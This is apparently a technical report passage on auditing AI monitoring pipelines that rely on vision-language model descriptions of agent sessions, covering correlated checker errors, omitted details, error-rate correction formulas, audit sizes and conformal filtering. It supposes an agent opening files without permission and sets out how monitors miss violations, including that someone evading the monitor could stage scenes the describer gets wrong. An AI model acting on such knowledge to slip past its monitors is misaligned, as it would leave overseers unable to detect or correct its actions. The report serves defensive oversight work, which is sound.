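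In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from each of 452 photographs and asked nine models from 2026 whether that part was visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" between 40% and 70% of the time, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 47%. Human annotators were correct 98% of the time. On the original photographs, the models were correct 94% to 100% of the time.

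Rerunning the test changed 5% to 23% of each model's verdicts on whether the part was missing, but no model's overall rate moved by more than four percentage points. An operator could send the changed answers to a person for review, but this would probably miss most of the errors, since the models were wrong about half the time and changed far fewer verdicts.

### Asking a different model

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. On 73 of the 452 edited photographs, all nine models failed to report the missing part. Based on the published rates, this would have happened on less than one photograph if their errors had been independent.

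Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for such false agreement. If two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%, five times as many. The worst case is 5%, when the weaker checker accepts every false claim the stronger one accepts.

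Two models from different families can still accept the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on written claims, using probes to read a verdict from each model's activations. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But mixed pairs both accepted 8.9% of false claims, only slightly less than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A more accurate second checker may therefore help more than one from a different family.

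VLMs share errors too. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 older VLMs from eight families on three sets of questions about images. On one set, the correlation between models' accuracy on individual questions averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Together, the 17 models carried about as much information as three independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, depending on the set, the best model was right but the models' combined vote was wrong.

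Some of this correlation arises because certain images are hard for every model, but the agreement is misleading whatever the cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong, so using better models may not reduce the problem. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six examples where three separately trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer and ignored the relevant part of the image. The researchers chose these examples because the models failed in this way, so the examples show that such failures can happen but not how often.

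Adding a second model's scores can still help. When Saito and colleagues averaged the scores of Llama 4 and GPT-5-mini, the AUC was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than that of the better model alone for seven of the eight captioners.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. When the models answered in text, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted, after a correction for their general tendency to say yes.

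Checking answers for contradictions can't expose a consistent mistake. If two models both accept the claim that an expense form has a receipt and reject the claim that the receipt field is empty, their answers don't contradict each other, even if the form has no receipt.

### Object detectors and text recognition

A program that doesn't write text may be less prone to the language habits that lead a VLM to invent things. Some early checks were very cheap. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. They averaged its score for the whole caption with its scores for each noun:

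score = [*c*(caption) + *c*(noun 1) + … + *c*(noun *N*)] / (*N* + 1).

On photographs from MSCOCO, this raised the share of cases in which CLIP picked the caption without false objects from 22.6% to 62.2%. But averaging can hide an invented object, because in a caption with nine nouns, the invented one contributes only a tenth of the score. Nouns also don't cover colours or positions. Saito and colleagues didn't test this method, but on their captions, two related matching models had an average AUC of only 0.52 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

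Object detectors search an image for a named thing. *PatchGate* (2026), a paper on making captions more faithful, notes that they help only with objects they cover and recognise accurately. On the photographs in *MissingBench-Verified*, three detectors had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.64, and one of them, Grounding DINO, falsely detected the removed part in 89% of the edited photographs. This test is difficult, and detectors may be better at detecting that a whole object, such as a forklift, is absent.

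A VLM may keep a wrong answer even when a detector correctly contradicts it. Luo and colleagues gave each model its own first answer together with a simulated report that the detector had not found the part. The models still kept between 44% and 85% of their wrong answers. A pipeline would be safer if it flagged the disagreement instead of letting the VLM resolve it. All the simulated reports were true, so the experiment doesn't show how often a false report would make a model abandon a correct answer.

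Text recognition suits screenshots better. Misread text was the most common kind of error in the screenshot captions in *DetailVerifyBench*, and a program can compare amounts exactly. If the description of the expense form gives €480.00 and the recognised text contains only €840.00, the pipeline can flag the claim without using a VLM. However, text recognition can also misread the screen, and a matching number may belong to a different field.

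### Finding what the description leaves out

All these checks test only what the description states, so they cannot find omissions. A description that mentioned only the man's red jacket would pass every check while leaving out the blocked fire exit. Some checkers explicitly allow omissions. For example, *Symbal* (2026), which looks for recurring errors in captions, includes a prompt that says "omission is acceptable" in a claim.

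Telling the judge to look for missing facts is a weak remedy. The judges in *VIABLE* had evidence omission on their list of error types and still often failed to identify it.

A fixed list of questions works better when the operator knows what matters. Luo and colleagues asked five models to list every visible part of an object, and the models left out 10% to 14% of the parts the researchers were checking for. When asked directly about a part that was present, the same models were right 96% to 100% of the time. For expense forms, the list could cover the contents of each field and the text of any notice. The pipeline can try to answer each question from the image and again from the description, then flag any question that can be answered only from the image.

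Asking a model directly about a detail can also lead it to invent that detail. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the removed part off its list for 73% of the edited photographs, but when asked about the part by name, it answered "not visible" for only 54%. "What, if anything, is in the receipt field?" is probably safer than "Is there a receipt?", though the wording needs testing.

The questions also need a rule for what counts as an omission. Lee and colleagues counted an event as omitted from a video description if the text didn't convey its core, but ignored missing details such as colour or clothing unless these changed what the event was. An overseer may need a different rule, since the colour of a jacket can identify a thief.

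Any list of questions will miss some details, such as pallets blocking a fire exit, because few people would think to ask about them. A second description can reveal these details. In *PoSh* (2025), annotators compared a generated description with a correct one and marked the details that the generated one lacked. A monitoring pipeline has no correct description to compare against, but it can have another model describe the image without seeing the first description. It then checks the image for each claim that appears only in the second description. Any such claim that the image supports and that matters to the reader is an omission from the first description.

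The overlap between the two descriptions also gives a rough estimate of how many facts are missing from both. Suppose the first contains 30 relevant true facts, the second contains 24, and 20 appear in both. The second then contains two-thirds of the first's facts. If it also contains two-thirds of all relevant facts, there are 24 ÷ 2/3 = 36 in total. The two descriptions together contain 34 different facts, so about two are probably missing from both.

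This calculation assumes that the models omit details independently. If both tend to leave out the background, their descriptions will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The operator could have a person describe a sample of the images and count how many relevant facts neither model reported.

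## Putting a bound on the errors of a monitoring pipeline

Claim checkers and inspections of the machine can remove some errors from a monitoring pipeline, but an operator also needs to know how many remain. Estimating that number requires many sessions, including some that people have checked against the original screenshots or footage.

### How small errors add up

If a report contains 20 claims and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About 33% of such reports therefore contain at least one error.

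Errors in real descriptions are not independent, because one invented object can lead to others. *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (2025) reports that in a series of images, an early mistake leads to more mistakes in later frames. A dark or cluttered scene can also cause several errors at once.

When errors cluster, fewer reports contain one, but the faulty reports contain more of them. Suppose 10% of scenes are hard, and claims about them are wrong 11% of the time, compared with 1% for other scenes. The average is still 2%, but about 25% of reports now contain an error instead of 33%. If all 20 claims in a report were always right or wrong together, only 2% of reports would contain an error. The share would be highest, at 40%, if no report contained more than one error. A 2% error rate per claim is therefore consistent with anywhere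 from 2% to 40% of reports being faulty, so an operator who needs that share has to count the faulty reports.

An auditor who checked only the first claim in each report could greatly underestimate the error rate. In captions by the older model LLaVA-1.5, *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) found an invented object in 6.7% of first claims that mentioned objects, but in 19.9% of fourth and later ones.

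### A pipeline with 10,000 sessions

In a hypothetical pipeline, an agent runs 10,000 sessions in a month, and 1% of them contain a violation, such as opening files the agent had no permission to read. A monitor reads a description of each session, catches 80% of the violations, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other sessions.

| | Violations | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
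| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged sessions, or 14%, contain a violation.

These figures assume that the descriptions always include the decisive detail. Suppose instead that they omit it in 15% of violations, and that the monitor misses all of those. It then catches 80% of the remaining 85 violations, or 68, and misses 32 in total. Even a perfect monitor that saw only the descriptions could catch only 85.

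The problem would be hard to detect from the number of alarms, which falls only from 575 to 563, while chance alone makes the monthly total vary by about 23 (one standard deviation). Invented violations are easier to notice. If the describer invented a violation in 2% of harmless sessions and the monitor flagged all of those sessions, there would be about 188 extra alarms, and reviewers who opened the screenshots would see the mistakes.

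Adding a second monitor helps less than it would if the two monitors' errors were independent. Two monitors that each catch 80% of violations would together catch 96 of 100 if their misses were independent. If both read the same descriptions, they would catch about 82, because neither can catch the 15 violations that the describer left out. Their other misses probably overlap too, since different models often make the same mistakes.

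### Correcting the flagged rate

The monitor in the made-up pipeline flagged 5.75% of sessions, and the operator wants to know what share of all sessions contained a violation. This requires two figures from a sample that people have checked. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the monitor flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless sessions that it does not flag, here 95%.

Write θ for the true rate of violations, *p* for the flagged rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. The flagged sessions consist of the violations caught and the false alarms:

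*p* = *Se* × θ + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

*p* = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × θ + 1 − *Sp*,

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for model judges. For the original pipeline, θ is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75, or 1%, which is the true rate.

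The people who check the sample need to look at the screenshots. If they read only the descriptions, they will label a session harmless whenever the describer has omitted the violation. In the pipeline with omissions, they would still measure a sensitivity of 80%, because the monitor catches 68 of the 85 violations they can see. The formula would then give an estimated true rate of 0.84%, instead of the 1% it gives with the correct sensitivity of 68%.

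Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade answers. They also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval is

θ ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1),

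where *n* is the number of sessions the monitor judged, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and violating sessions that people labelled.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and used a tenth of the human votes to measure its errors. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could separate only models of clearly different quality.

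The correction works much less well for rare violations. If people label 100 sessions of each kind in the made-up pipeline, the interval runs from 0% to 6.7%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Measuring it as 95.5% instead of 95% changes the estimate from 1% to 1.7%, and measuring it as 94.5% changes it to 0.3%. Labelling 2,000 harmless sessions still leaves an interval of 0% to 2.4%. Someone who reviewed 2,000 random sessions and counted the violations would get an interval of about 0.6% to 1.4% without the monitor.

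Lee and colleagues derive a general condition that explains this. For a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case, the correction beats direct counting with the same number of human labels only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. The correction is therefore better suited to estimating how often an agent succeeds than how often it does something forbidden.

The formula can give a negative rate. In the made-up pipeline, this happens whenever the monitor flags fewer than 5% of sessions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier with a specificity of 96.8% and sets the corrected rate to zero if the classifier marks fewer than 3.2% of cases. A rate set to zero this way isn't evidence that there are no cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below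 zero because the estimate of specificity was based on three labels.

Another approach starts from the human count and uses the monitor only to adjust it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a method of this kind, PPI++, coped better with poor judges in simulations. Its estimate is

θ = *h* + λ(*p* − *p*ₛ),

where *h* is the rate people found in their sample, *p*ₛ is the flagged rate in that sample, *p* is the flagged rate elsewhere, and λ is a weight chosen to reduce random variation. Suppose people find violations in 1.2% of 1,000 sessions, and the monitor flags 6.5% of that sample but only 5.75% of the rest. The sample probably contains slightly too many violations. With a weight of 0.14, which suits this pipeline, the estimate falls to 1.1%. For violations this rare, the adjustment narrows the interval only slightly.

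### How many sessions people need to check

If a fraction *r* of sessions contain an error, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 random checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Finding one error raises the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error.

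Each of the 300 checks has to come from a different session. Checking 20 claims in each of 15 reports also makes 300 checks, but errors tend to cluster within reports. With the hard and easy scenes described earlier, those 300 checks would give only about as much information as 160 independent ones.

Human reviewers miss errors too. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently review 80 conversations with a text-based agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, and eight of these conversations were the same. If a reviewer notices only half of the errors, a clean audit of 300 sessions puts an upper bound of 2% on the true error rate instead of 1%.

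Audits also have to include sessions the monitor did not flag, since only those can contain missed violations. Zhang and colleagues describe a batch of 100 conversations in which an automatic quality gate flagged nothing but human review confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen formula can't correct for this, because its estimate is never positive when the flagged rate is zero.

The model behind that gate had often detected the defects. It wrote notes about suspected bugs for 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use the notes and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. Testing the model alone would not have exposed this fault, so an audit needs to compare the original session with the pipeline's final decision.

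In the made-up pipeline, 20 violations remain among the 9,425 sessions that the monitor did not flag. A random check of 300 of these sessions would find none of them about 53% of the time. The operator could then conclude only that the monitor had missed fewer than about 94 violations. Since the pipeline caught 80, the operator could say that it catches at least 46% of violations, but could not confirm the real figure of 80%.

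A larger audit gives a much better estimate. Suppose people review all 575 flagged sessions and 3,000 random unflagged ones, and find 80 violations in the flagged group and six in the unflagged sample. Scaling the six up to all unflagged sessions gives about 19 missed violations, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 41. The total is then between 87 and 121, so the true rate is 0.9% to 1.2% and the pipeline catches between 66% and 92% of violations. The interval for the true rate is narrower than the one from the Rogan-Gladen formula because people have removed the false alarms, so the result no longer depends on an estimate of specificity.

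If the operator controls the computer, checking its files can reduce the work needed for some of these reviews. Withholding images as a control measures one known type of describer failure, but a random audit can also find failures that nobody thought to test for.

### Conformal filtering

An audit estimates how many errors the pipeline makes, while conformal filtering is meant to limit how many reach the reader by deleting the claims that seem least reliable. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to image descriptions with a system called ConfLVLM.

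ConfLVLM splits a description into claims and scores how well each one fits the image. It then deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold. It sets the threshold using a calibration set of images and descriptions whose claims are already labeled true or false. For each calibration image, it finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim.

Suppose that, in the previous section's description of the loading bay, the claim about the white van scores 0.9, the one about the three boxes 0.7, the one about the red jacket 0.6 and the one about the forklift 0.3. The claims about the boxes and the forklift are false, so removing both requires a threshold of 0.7 for this image. That threshold also deletes the true claim about the jacket.

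The system sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest. For *n* calibration images and a permitted error rate of α, it uses the threshold in position

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 images and a permitted rate of 10%, this is the 361st threshold. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 places in the order. The chance that the chosen threshold is high enough is therefore at least 361/401, or 90%. This holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores make the filter delete more.

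Li and colleagues tested ConfLVLM on 500 everyday photographs, with GPT-4o labelling the claims. Before filtering, 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained at least one error. With a permitted rate of 10%, the filter cut this share to about 10% and removed 95.3% of the false claims. The 87.8% is a share of descriptions, according to the results section, although the abstract presents it as an error rate for claims.

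Judging by the published scores, most of the claims the filter deleted were true. About a third of those deleted from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions were false. For GPT-4o-mini, a more accurate model, about 5% were false, so the filter removed roughly 18 true claims for every false one. GPT-4o-mini's false claims were rarer and harder to tell apart from its true ones.

The guarantee also counts an empty description as correct. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) reports that ConfLVLM deleted every claim in 57% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. If 10% of all the descriptions still contain an error, the guarantee holds, but about 23% of the descriptions that have any text left contain an error.

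An operator can set ConfLVLM to tolerate small errors by choosing how many error points a description may contain. For photographs, an invented object counts as three points and any other error as one. For invoices, a wrong amount or date counts as three. In a test on chest X-ray reports, tolerating three points instead of none cut the share of empty reports by more than half. Omissions never count toward the total, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

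### Better scores and a second look

IntroConformal tries to delete fewer true claims by using a better score. It asks the model that wrote the description whether each claim is true, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)].

The guarantee also differs in that it limits the average share of false claims in a filtered description, again counting an empty description as free of errors. The target was 10%, but allowing for the many thresholds tried raised the guaranteed limit to 17%, with 90% confidence. The measured rates were below 8% in every test.

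| Model and images | Empty descriptions: ConfLVLM → IntroConformal | True claims among those deleted: ConfLVLM → IntroConformal |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, everyday photographs | 57% → 25% | 66% → 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, everyday photographs | 30% → 0% | 92% → 88% |
| LLaVA-1.5, invoices | 77% → 40% | 56% → 54% |
| LLaVA-1.5, birds, cars and dogs | 61% → 78% | 59% → 60% |

The new score usually left far fewer descriptions empty, but most of the claims it deleted were still true. With LLaVA-1.5, it did worse than the old score on pictures of birds, cars and dogs.

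The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels in the calibration set. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, the filter became more cautious, and the share of empty descriptions from LLaVA-1.5 rose from 25% to 54%. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because if the labeller always overlooks one kind of error, the filter may let those errors through while appearing to meet its target. GPT-5.4 labelled the claims about invoices, and a person who reviewed a sample of its labels on invoices and fine-grained captions agreed with 86% of them.

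*Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BCEA, a system that examines enlarged parts of the image before discarding a borderline claim. The paper tests it on 1,563 captions by LLaVA-1.5, using one randomly chosen object from each so that the claims are independent. Of these claims, 20.6% were false. To guarantee that fewer than 10% of the claims it kept were false, BCEA could keep only 34% of all claims, compared with 24% for an ordinary filter. Both methods therefore discarded more than half of the true claims. With a limit of 5%, neither could keep any claims.

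Filtering could do more harm than good in the made-up pipeline. The describer already omits the decisive detail in 15 of the 100 violations. Suppose a filter deletes that detail from 10% of the other 85 descriptions. The number of violations caught then falls from 68 to about 61, even though the filtered descriptions contain fewer false statements. An operator can avoid some of this loss by marking doubtful claims as unverified instead of deleting them, and having a person review the important ones. The guarantee then covers only the unmarked claims, but the reader still learns that something may need checking.

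### When the model or the scenes change

A clean audit or a calibrated threshold applies only to sessions like the ones people checked. However, Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate remains unbiased if violations become more or less common, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But a new describer, a new monitor or a redesigned program can change both.

Fiedler shows that a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on whose answers it grades. Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this number, so a small value greatly magnifies any calibration error. Fiedler found that using the same calibration for both models could produce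 a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

Conformal guarantees stop holding for the same reason. Atabuzzaman and colleagues note that further training or a new model version requires recalibration. Even a change meant to improve the pipeline can break the guarantee. When Xu and colleagues added the enlarged views but kept the old threshold, the rate of false claims exceeded the limit in all 300 test runs. The enlarged views had raised the scores of false claims as well as true ones.

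A limit on the overall error rate can also hide failures on one kind of scene. If 1% of sessions use a new accounting program and half of their descriptions are wrong, those errors add only half a percentage point to the overall rate. To show that the error rate for that program is below 1%, the operator would need to check about 300 sessions that use it and find no errors. Past sessions are an even weaker guide when someone is trying to evade the monitor, since they can create the scenes that the describer gets wrong.

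Regular checks can reveal some of these changes. Suppose an operator reviews ten random unflagged sessions a day, and an update leaves unnoticed violations in 5% of them. The operator would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation within six days. But the omissions in the made-up pipeline raise the rate of missed violations among unflagged sessions only from 0.21% to 0.34%, and ten checks a day could take years to establish a difference that small.
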